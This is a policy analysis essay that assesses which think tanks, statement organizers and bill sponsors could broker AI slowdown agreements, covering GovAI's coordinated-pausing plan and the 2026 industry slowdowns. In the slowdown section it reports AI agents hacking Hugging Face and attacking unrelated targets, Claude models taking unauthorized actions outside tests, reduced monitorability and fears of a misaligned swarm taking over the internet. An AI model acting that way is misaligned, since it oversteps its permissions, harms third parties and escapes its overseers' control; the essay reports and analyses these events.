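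How much of the order RAND wrote is unclear. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), set out the competing accounts in a letter to Matheny. POLITICO had reported that RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for the fourth section. A RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND later said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that its researchers gave technical help when policymakers asked. These accounts could all be true if Matheny's staff did the drafting, though by then RAND had good reason to play down its part.

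Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee. But the official testified less than six weeks before Biden signed it, when the White House had probably settled much of the text, so the testimony may have followed the draft instead of shaping it.

Sella Nevo, who ran a RAND center that studied how to protect model weights, told VentureBeat that he had not known about the order. He said its provisions on weights had already appeared in voluntary commitments made months before his report. He also objected to POLITICO's "conspiratorial tone," saying that advising policymakers "is literally what we do." Agencies have in fact asked RAND for such help for decades.

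The stronger objection is that while RAND's researchers were helping with rules that Anthropic would have to follow, Matheny sat on the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects part of its board. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but an official who wanted disinterested advice might still have preferred a think tank whose head was not a trustee. Cruz was still calling Matheny a trustee in September 2024, based on a year-old press release, although VentureBeat had reported that his term would end in December 2023.

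However much of it RAND drafted, the order restrained companies by requiring them to report to an outside body. METR has never been able to require a company to do anything. But the order's force came entirely from the president, and Trump revoked it less than fifteen months after it was issued.

### From bad science to "doomerism"

On December 14, 2023, just before POLITICO's story appeared, six leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) because they were worried about how its new AI Safety Institute would choose outside researchers to fund. Three were Democrats and three were Republicans, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023), from Valerie Foushee's office.

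The lawmakers complained that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and had not benefited from experts' criticism. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) adds that they did not want to pay for invalid evaluation methods or for research hidden by corporate secrecy. The article mentions neither RAND nor effective altruism. The same committee had invited Matheny and CSET's executive director to testify that June, according to the record of the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) hearing. A think tank could meet the lawmakers' demands by publishing its methods and sending its work out for review.

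Cruz, who wrote nine months later, was much harder to satisfy. He accused RAND of serving large AI companies and of helping the Biden administration censor Americans online. To support the censorship charge, he cited contracts under which the Department of Homeland Security had paid RAND to study misinformation. Having a range of clients usually protects RAND, but here it gave a critic of its AI work a second reason to attack.

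By 2025 the complaint was about Matheny's beliefs. In Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, an unnamed former defense official accused him of "inserting personnel who share his AI-doomerism worldview" into government and its contractors. The best evidence was a 2017 speech to an effective altruism forum, in which Matheny said there was "a lot of low-hanging fruit within government positions" for effective altruists and that even fairly junior officials could have great influence.

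Matheny did say this, and it sounds bad to anyone who already distrusts the movement. But many causes encourage their supporters to take government jobs, and nothing Fox News quoted from the speech calls for halting AI. As evidence that RAND was still promoting regulation, the article cited social media posts about cybersecurity and about people using chatbots for therapy, topics most officials would find unremarkable.

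RAND's spokesperson replied that Matheny wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service, and that existential threat was "not the lens" through which RAND approaches AI. The spokesperson also said much of RAND's analysis addressed Trump's AI Action Plan, including its sections on evaluations, secure data centers, energy, cybersecurity and biosecurity.

### What the Trump administration wants from RAND

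Matheny was still RAND's president and chief executive in April 2026, when it announced new trustees (RAND, 2026). In March, he had put Matan Chorev in charge of the division that studies global and emerging risks. The division includes the Center for AI, Security, and Technology and the Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence (RAND, *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director*, 2026).

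The administration has also kept working with RAND. RAND lists the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office among its 2025 clients. In June 2025, the Pentagon's research and engineering office gave RAND a two-year order worth up to $32.4 million without considering other bidders, according to HigherGov, though nothing in the record ties the order to AI. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed RAND, METR and SecureBio among the partners of its AI testing center. These partners let the center use private benchmarks and data, but are not necessarily paid for it.

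So RAND has kept its place in Washington despite the campaign against Matheny. Officials seem mainly to want help keeping AI secure and using it well. For example, RAND's *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) starts from the War Department's "rapid integration" of AI and proposes research on how that changes the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The proposals followed five workshops that brought together specialists in AI safety and in deterrence.

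Security work can still lead to restraint, because a company that must protect its model weights from spies may have to delay a model until its defenses are ready. It can agree to the delay without endorsing any theory about runaway AI. The AI Action Plan calls for security standards for AI data centers, with help from federally funded research centers where appropriate. RAND runs four such research centers, so it is well placed to influence the standards.

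### GovAI's plan for a conditional pause

GovAI works less closely with the White House, and it has thought harder about how a pause might operate. Its September 2023 paper *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that frontier companies stop certain work only after a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping someone make a biological weapon.

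The company whose model failed would stop training it. It would also stop developing and releasing similar models, restrict access to those already on the market, and hold back related research. Other developers would learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. The first company would then contain the model, find out why it had failed, and add safeguards. Work would resume once the model met a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one it had failed.

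Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run this scheme, which differ mainly in who holds the power.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who makes companies pause | Who lets work resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | No one, though the public can apply pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | Outside auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | Developers together |
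| Mutual auditor | One shared auditor | The auditor, under its contracts | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | Outside auditor | A regulator, with fines | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest version to start because nobody has to sign a contract or pass a law. Companies publish their test results before a release, researchers examine them, and public criticism pressures the companies to pause if the results are bad. But companies may care more about money and prestige than about criticism, and a company that runs its own tests can design them so that its models pass. Alaga and Schuett prefer every other version to this one.

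Under a pausing agreement, companies sign a contract to pause when any of them reports a failed test, and independent arbitrators settle disputes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could instead make pausing in these cases a condition of membership. A company could still break the agreement and pay the penalty, so the penalty would have to exceed what the company expected to earn by not pausing.

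The contract might also be illegal. American and European competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and a joint promise to stop developing a product looks a lot like one. Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust experts, suggest that companies could make separate commitments and have a third party relay the warnings. They caution that an American court might not accept public benefit as a defense.

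A mutual auditor could be that third party. All the companies would hire the same organization to test their frontier models and authorize it to warn the other companies when a model failed. Alaga and Schuett think this comes close to the best balance between what would help society and what companies might accept. In 2023 they knew of only one organization that could do the job, the team that became METR. They also considered letting companies choose different auditors, but worried that a company that was behind might then welcome a failed test as a chance to catch up.

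A legal requirement would be the most reliable version and the only one in which elected governments have a say. Alaga and Schuett eventually want one, but they expect legislation to be slow, companies to lobby for weaker rules, and some regulators to be lenient with the industry. A government could act sooner using powers it already has.

Alaga and Schuett don't answer the hardest question about their plan, which is how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause and how similar another company's model must be before that company has to pause too. A company and a safety group could both endorse coordinated pausing and still disagree about whether any actual model warrants it. An intermediary would need to negotiate those thresholds with little guidance from the paper.

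A pause could also backfire if the leading company triggered one dishonestly to hold back its rivals, or if companies kept improving their methods on small models and then made a sudden leap when the pause ended. Alaga and Schuett thought the fear that China would catch up was overblown, partly because Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier language models. That argument is much weaker now, since CNAS (March 2026) describes increasingly capable Chinese models that China's military wants to use in its command and intelligence systems.

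Still, the paper shows that a think tank can design a pause without campaigning for one. People can support the plan without believing that AI development should stop today. A company that believes its models are safe should expect to pass the tests, so it can agree to the rule more easily than to a halt. The plan isn't completely separate from activism, though, because voluntary pausing works only if someone applies pressure. Alaga and Schuett recommend that independent researchers and civil society groups apply it.

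### Which parts exist now

Companies and governments have adopted much of the testing. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett knew of no evaluations for a model's ability to exploit software vulnerabilities or develop weapons. NIST's testing center now assesses models for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. Companies publish risk reports. Anthropic at first gave only selected companies access to Mythos, which is roughly what a developer whose model looks dangerous would do under the voluntary version.

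The NIST center, since renamed CAISSI, is also something like a shared tester. It has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, CIO Dive reports. But NIST says results are shared confidentially, to improve safeguards and evaluation methods. GovAI's auditor would have to tell rivals about a failure and could forbid a company from resuming work. Neither NIST nor CIO Dive mentions CAISSI having such a duty or power.

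The Accord moved further from a mutual auditor by letting each company hire its own auditor. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Tom Wheeler (2026) of the Brookings Institution objected that it leaves companies free to define the scope of their own oversight. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, may let the companies set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. GovAI could use this feature of the Accord, because such a body could make coordinated pausing a condition of membership, as GovAI once proposed for the Frontier Model Forum. There is no sign yet that the companies want this.

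The federal government came close to a more formal system in May 2026, when Trump considered an executive order on AI oversight. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, names David Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg among those who persuaded him not to sign. Alaga and Schuett had warned that companies would lobby, but they expected lobbying to weaken rules rather than block them entirely.

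A few weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did force a kind of halt, with export controls that led Anthropic to take down its latest models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) says the controls effectively created a licensing regime that could spread to other companies. Lutnick used existing powers, as GovAI had suggested a government might, and the effect was quick. But the controls applied only to Anthropic, so they did not require its rivals to stop similar work. Anthropic also had no shared test it could use to check beforehand whether its models would be allowed. GovAI's plan would make this more predictable for companies, which may be its main appeal to them after the events of June.

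No company is publicly known to have promised to stop its own work if a rival's model fails a test. That promise is central to the scheme, and without it a company that pauses alone still risks losing its lead.

### CSET, CNAS and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

CSET has depended on Open Philanthropy far more than RAND has. Open Philanthropy gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all its money, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). When Matheny went to the White House, he recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET under a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it.

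Buchanan became one of the main designers of the limits on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged Trump to keep. The Examiner presents this as a possible conflict of interest because Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, but concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan says he followed every ethics rule, answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and was hired under a law that Trump has used as well. His case is good evidence that CSET's people can shape policy, but not that they can restrain American AI companies, since the chip rules were aimed at China.

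The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is closer to the defense establishment. Its founders, Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell, went on to senior posts in Democratic administrations. It too has had Open Philanthropy money, but in its March 2026 report on frontier models in defense, it praised the "appropriate urgency" of current policy, which aims for an "AI-first" military. Officials in a hurry to use AI would probably listen to CNAS about doing so safely. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy is younger and much smaller. It grew out of Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism. Critics could do it more harm by pointing to its origins, because it lacks RAND's decades of government work and CNAS's ties to the military.

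Sending staff into government builds trust with one administration but can make the next one distrustful. Pirate Wires reports that most of Biden's top AI officials have since moved to universities and think tanks. A Republican official could easily conclude that they are waiting there to return to government.

### What a think tank cannot promise

Think tanks are good at getting people to discuss a bargain before anyone has to commit to it. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games that RAND ran about severe economic disruption caused by AI. Participants worked out what governments would need to prepare before a crisis in which they might lose control of the technology. A similar game could let a company's executives and a regulator try out GovAI's pausing rules and see where they disagree.

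Think tanks have little leverage in negotiations with companies. A think tank has no members who will stop protesting if a company makes a concession, and it cannot punish a company that breaks a promise. RAND also says it does "not advocate for specific policies or political outcomes." Its researchers do make recommendations, as they did before the 2023 order, but that rule makes it hard for RAND to spend months pressing a company to accept one.

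RAND could still reassure legislators by telling a congressional committee that a company's testing scheme was sound. But it would then share responsibility for whether the scheme worked, and it couldn't inspect the company afterward unless the company or the government authorized it to.

### Verdict

RAND has the strongest standing with governments in this group. Two administrations with opposite views of AI safety have used its work, and it has kept its federal clients despite two years of attacks on its chief executive. Companies have less reason to welcome it. OpenAI may remember that Tasha McCauley of RAND and Helen Toner of CSET were both on the board that fired Sam Altman in 2023. RAND's demands and tactics are far from those of pause activists, although it shares donors with other AI safety groups. It once helped bring about real restraint through a presidential order, but that restraint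 did not survive the change of president.

GovAI has the best plan for a bargain but little power to bring one about. Its conditional pause is moderate enough for a company to consider, and close enough to what activists want that some might accept it as a first step. GovAI needs an auditor or a government to adopt the plan, and so far auditors and governments have adopted the tests but not the pause.

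CSET and CNAS can get ideas to officials, though more easily under Democrats. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy can add research. None of the three is publicly known to have made a frontier company hold back a model, and none has evident influence over activists. All these think tanks would be more useful for drafting an agreement than for negotiating or enforcing it.

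## The organizers and signatories of expert statements

Organizers of public statements have experience getting people at AI companies to sign a common text, whereas a think tank can draft an agreement that no company ever signs. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to sign the same sentence about human extinction. In 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier companies asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible. An organizer, or a signer everyone respects, might be able to turn that kind of agreement into a bargain.

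### What people would sign

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that the signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover "all key actors," with a government moratorium if the companies didn't agree quickly. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking anyone to end all AI research or withdraw existing products. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but not the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who would have had to stop work.

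Two months later all three signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which reads in part: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority." It groups the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The organizers kept it to 22 words to avoid disagreement among the signers, according to *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against 'risk of extinction'*. It calls for no specific action, so Sam Altman could sign it and still train larger models without contradicting himself. The signatories listed in the center's *Statement on AI Risk* also include Bill Gates, Congressman Ted Lieu and professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, but the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leaders from Meta had signed.

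The Global Call for AI Red Lines appeared in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, and left negotiators to decide what those things should be. Senior staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but the companies' chief executives did not.

A month later the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing AI that surpasses human intelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and "strong public buy-in." Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organization, reported more than 29,000 signatures and named Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the signers. The heads of the frontier companies did not sign, which is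 unsurprising because several had announced that they were trying to build superintelligence.

The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed on July 28. The signers warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that the world may need "the option to buy time." They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down, but don't ask anyone to slow down now. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

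| Statement | What the signers want | Company leaders who signed | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month stop to training the largest models | None from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic | No |
| Extinction sentence, May 2023 | Priority for the risk of extinction | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Hard to say, since no action would settle it |
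| AI Red Lines, September 2025 | An international agreement by the end of 2026 | Senior staff, but no heads of frontier companies | No sign of an agreement in early December |
| Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban until scientists and the public are satisfied | No heads of frontier companies | No |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | US support for developing tools to slow AI | Anthropic's head and several chief scientists | Not yet |

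Company leaders will evidently sign a warning, or a request that the government prepare for a slowdown, but they won't sign a text that tells them to stop. An organizer who wants their signatures therefore has to leave out the demand to stop, which is what a negotiator would most need them to accept.

### What the statements changed

Six months after the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute listed what had happened since. The EU had strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings, and the White House had called emergency meetings. But politicians had other reasons to pay attention, since ChatGPT had come out four months before the letter and the EU had been working on its law since 2021. In the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the psychologist Gary Marcus, who signed the letter, complained of "lots of photo opportunities,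 but not enough action."

With the one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organizers had the more modest aim of bringing the risk further into the "overton window," the range of political views people can express without seeming extreme. Politicians did discuss extinction more openly afterward, and Britain held the first international summit on AI safety that November. The signatures may have helped, but the company chiefs already had access to governments. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Amodei had discussed existential threats with Britain's prime minister six days before the statement appeared.

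*Pacing the Frontier* quickly won some support in Congress. On August 4 Representative Josh Gottheimer (2026), a New Jersey Democrat, endorsed it and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road for AI." The signers had not asked for mandatory rules, but their milder request gave him an occasion to do so. Reactions abroad to the wider push for a slowdown were less encouraging. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, found policymakers divided over how to balance safety and innovation. China called the push a "Cold War tactic," according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. The accusation matters because the signers want an international effort, and nearly all the leaders on their list work for American companies.

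### The slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI was the first to act. On August 7 it said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous level in its safety framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported that the company was pausing work and slowing the model down. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited as its reasons the evidence about Astra and the incident in which its agents had hacked Hugging Face. It described tighter security for its research environments, closer monitoring of models' written reasoning, and more work on alignment. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

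Anthropic announced its own changes on August 31, after four incidents in which Claude models took unauthorized actions outside their tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) adds that the company had previously said it would not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards. According to Cotra, both companies reported slowing reinforcement learning in particular.

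On September 12, three days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective," attacking targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

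Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with governments helping where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, the democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states.

He still thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers would have had little to study during the extra months. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show such behavior, and he thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. This is a reasonable objection to the letter's timing, but a less persuasive answer to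 its signers' demand for verification, which the companies could have started working on in 2023.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably. Hassabis also called for a slowdown. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) described a global campaign gaining traction. Karpf was more skeptical. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. He objected to letting the industry police itself. Whatever Amodei's motives, a limit on everyone's progress would tend to preserve the leader's position.

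The calls had less effect than seemed likely. OpenAI had released Astra by September 15. Less than a month after OpenAI had described its plans for closer monitoring, *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reported concerns that the model was harder to monitor for misaligned behavior. PBS News' *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development* (2026) reports that many of the executives who met Trump on September 29 had called for a slowdown. But none of the four commitments in the White House Accord limits how fast a company may develop AI.

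Anthropic went further on November 30, when Amodei announced that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a law that includes "speed limits" to keep AI from taking over its own development entirely. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable."

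### Did any statement cause them?

Amodei's essay came out in September, too late to have caused the August slowdowns. *Pacing the Frontier* could have caused them, since it appeared ten days before OpenAI slowed Astra. But OpenAI attributed its decision to an incident and a test result, and Anthropic described its changes as a response to its own incidents. Either company would have had good reason to act without the petition.

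OpenAI helped word the petition, which makes the influence even harder to trace. A company already thinking about slowing down would want the government to make its rivals do the same, and could have helped with the petition for that reason. Altman said he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI.

Anthropic's November delay is the most likely example of an argument leading a company to show restraint. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said the delay was not a response to any specific incident. But he had been making the argument himself for months. The delay also came less than four weeks after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that estimate seems at least as likely to have influenced the decision as a petition from July.

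The employees' statement did give the companies language they could use. Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from it, and a chief executive can say "pacing" without seeming to endorse the pause proposed in 2023. That probably made it easier for the others to agree with him in public, though this is a much smaller effect than causing a company to stop a training run.

### Are signatures worth anything?

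Signing an expert statement does not commit anyone to act on it. Musk signed the pause letter the same month he incorporated xAI, which later trained models more powerful than GPT-4. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei warned of extinction from AI and continued to build it. Six months after the letter, Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, complained that companies admitted a pause might be needed but couldn't or wouldn't say when or how one might happen.

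Signing may be risky for some people. On the day *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, 267 of its 1,134 signers were anonymous, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list (2026). Some of them may have feared for their jobs or their standing with colleagues, which was presumably not a concern for the chief scientist of a company that helped with the wording.

Defenders of statements reply that signatures make a view respectable. The Center for AI Safety says its one-sentence statement was meant to help people who found it hard to voice concerns, and to create "common knowledge" that many experts shared them. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, gave the same reason for signing in 2026. Without common knowledge, ten executives who each want to slow down might keep racing because each thinks the other nine don't want to.

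Whether common knowledge is enough depends on what the companies want. Suppose there are two companies. In invented units, each gets 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, while a company that slows down alone gets 0. If racing alone is worth 4, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios had in mind, and a signed statement does nothing to solve it. Somebody has to change the payoffs, for example with a fine.

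Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, because the winner would have a model it could not control. A company should then slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. A statement that raised its estimate from 40 to 60 percent would change its decision. Amodei and the other signers talk as if they are in this second situation.

But in either case a company gains when its rival slows down, so even a company that intends to race has a reason to sign. Its rivals know this, so its signature may not change their estimates much. Signatures are more useful when someone can check what the signers do next, which is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down.

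Respectability also depends on the audience. The signatures made the warning respectable among people who build AI. Axios observed that a cause once led by skeptics, academics and opponents of data centers now had the support of chief scientists. But Trump called the whole thing a hoax two days after Amodei's essay, and his allies took the builders' agreement as a sign of a plot.

### The Center for AI Safety

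The Center for AI Safety, which published the well-known one-sentence statement on AI risk, also does technical research. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, led the development of MMLU, a test of general knowledge that AI companies used for years to advertise their models. Technical staff at those companies know the center's work and don't need to be persuaded that it understands AI.

Hendrycks has also advised xAI and the data company Scale AI for a symbolic salary of one dollar. These ties give him access to the industry, and links to xAI, Musk's company, should hurt him less with Trump's allies than links to Anthropic would. But the ties also raise questions about his independence. In 2024 Hendrycks gave up his stake in Gray Swan, a startup that tests the safety of AI models, after critics said it could profit from SB 1047, a California bill that the center's advocacy arm was sponsoring.

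That advocacy arm is a problem for companies. They may welcome a researcher who finds flaws in their models, but be less open with one whose colleagues will soon be asking legislators for a law. A negotiator can benefit from such a threat, as Baron's model suggests, but only if the companies believe that a concession would end it. The center is better placed than METR or RAND to offer that, because it could change what it asks legislators for.

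It could not offer to quiet the rest of the movement. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a dispute among safety advocates over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing AI or to keep the most responsible ones in the lead. People on both sides could have signed the one-sentence statement of 2023, but they would not accept the same bargain with Anthropic.

The center's position in Washington is weaker than its moderate one-sentence statement suggests, because some of Trump's allies already held the early funding of Humans First, a former project of the center, against that group. The center also writes for an audience that includes campaigners. In October its newsletter covered both the White House Accord and the launch of Team Human, a movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). Critics have made accusations on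 less evidence, so they may treat this reporting as participation in the campaign, although it isn't.

### The Future of Life Institute

The pause letter made the Future of Life Institute well known and still determines how companies see it. When Amodei explained in 2026 why he had rejected an earlier slowdown, he linked to that letter. In a September 2023 statement from the institute, Aguirre accused AI corporations of "recklessly rushing" to build more powerful systems, so their executives are unlikely to see him as neutral.

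Yet the institute's policies that year were less extreme than its reputation. It wanted governments to require registration of large concentrations of computing power, set up rigorous audits, and license a powerful system only if its developer could prove it safe. Three years later Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license, and for blocking the training or deployment of models whose safety had not kept pace with their abilities. The proposals differ in detail, and Amodei would be writing rules for his own company. But the chief executive of a frontier company now supports measures close to those the institute recommended when he thought its letter made little sense.

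The institute gets little bargaining power from this because it has since called for a ban on superintelligence, which the companies have declared as their goal. It now fits the definition of a pause activist, although it uses letters and conferences rather than blockades. It may be more useful as a radical group that makes others look reasonable, though radical demands alone had little of that effect in the experiments by Simpson and his coauthors.

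Governments have been willing to work with the institute on the narrower subject of autonomous weapons. In September 2026 it cosponsored a forum in New York with six governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross, where ministers and UN officials called for negotiations on a treaty. An official who thinks a ban on superintelligence is absurd can still want rules for weapons that choose whom to kill. The institute has enough money for such long campaigns and doesn't need the companies' goodwill.

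### Yoshua Bengio, and bargaining for other people

Bengio signed the pause letter, as Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* records. He also signed the extinction sentence, the call for red lines and the Statement on Superintelligence. Judged by these signatures, he is as close to pause activists as the Future of Life Institute is. But in November 2023, less than eight months after the pause letter, governments at the British summit chose him to lead what became the International AI Safety Report. About thirty countries, including China, nominated experts to advise on it, as did the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

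A respected scientist can be acceptable where an organization with the same views would not be. Bengio won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for research that the companies' products depend on, and officials can consult him about the evidence without adopting his politics. He also has no frontier model to sell. But LawZero, the nonprofit he started in 2025 to build safer AI, has had money from the movement's funders: the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy.

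The governments also limited his job to summarizing research on what advanced AI can do, what could go wrong and how to reduce the risks. His report does not recommend policies. They accepted him as a judge of evidence, not as a representative of people who want a ban. The United States supported the report's first edition, in January 2025, but Bengio told TIME that it had declined to back the second, in February 2026.

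Bengio can't bargain for other people, because nobody has authorized him to. The 30,000 signers of the pause letter agreed only to its text. If he told Anthropic that a six-week delay was enough, he would be speaking for himself, and many people with similar fears would disagree. For example, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded to Amodei's November essay the day after it appeared. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the essay a step in the right direction, but wanted AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the US sought a deal with China.

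Bengio can give or withhold his endorsement, which companies would probably value more than that of any AI safety organization. He could also chair a negotiation between others. GovAI's plan for coordinated pausing doesn't specify how dangerous a model must be before companies stop work, and a panel under Bengio could propose an answer that both Chinese and American scientists might take seriously. Its proposal would be harder to dismiss as a Cold War tactic than a petition from the staff of American companies.

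The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* have leverage that Bengio lacks, because the companies can't easily do without them. Amodei says that when recruits tell a rival they chose Anthropic for some safety practice, the rival almost always becomes more interested in that practice. He has an obvious reason to favor this account, but it is plausible because AI companies compete so hard for researchers. The signers have not used this leverage together. They addressed their request to the US government instead of their employers, and no organization negotiates for them.

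### Verdict

Companies consider the Center for AI Safety credible as a research group, but less so as a lobbyist. Officials know it, but its early funding and its link to Humans First count against it in Washington under Trump. Its demands and tactics differ somewhat from those of pause activists, though it shares part of their audience. It has gotten rival executives to sign the same sentence, but it has not shown that it can get them to do anything afterward, and it has no authority over activists.

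The Future of Life Institute is a poor intermediary with frontier companies because it campaigns against what they are trying to build, and no company is publicly known to have slowed down at its request. Governments will work with it on autonomous weapons and might on other narrow questions. It has more standing with activists than the other candidates discussed so far, so it could help persuade them to accept an agreement that someone else had negotiated.

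Bengio has more credibility with governments than either organization, except perhaps in Washington, and companies respect his scientific work. He has signed the same demands as pause activists without losing that standing. He would make a good chair or arbitrator, but he can't guarantee that a company will show restraint or that the activists will consent. He would also need an organization's help to check whether each side had kept its word.

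## Sponsors of state AI safety laws

Since January 2026, the largest AI developers have had legal duties in California that a few small advocacy groups helped write. In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill by proposing it, helping draft it and lobbying for it, while a legislator introduces it. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced two bills on catastrophic risks from AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on September 29, 2024, and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. Two of the three sponsors worked on both, so comparing the bills gives a fairly good idea of what safety groups gain and lose by asking for less.

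### SB 1047 and SB 53

The sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, Encode Justice (a youth group now called Encode) and Economic Security California Action, which also campaigns on issues such as guaranteed income. The Secure AI Project, a policy nonprofit, replaced the center's advocacy arm as a sponsor of SB 53. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses describes both bills in *SB 53* (2025), and Gluck adds in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024) that SB 1047 would have imposed a form of liability on developers.

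| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Adopt one before training a model | Publish one and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of catastrophe is unreasonable | Publish a risk report before release |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Every year | Dropped |
| Liability for harm a model causes | A form of it | Dropped |
| Oversight | A new state board | Incident reports to the state, and fines of up to $1 million per violation |
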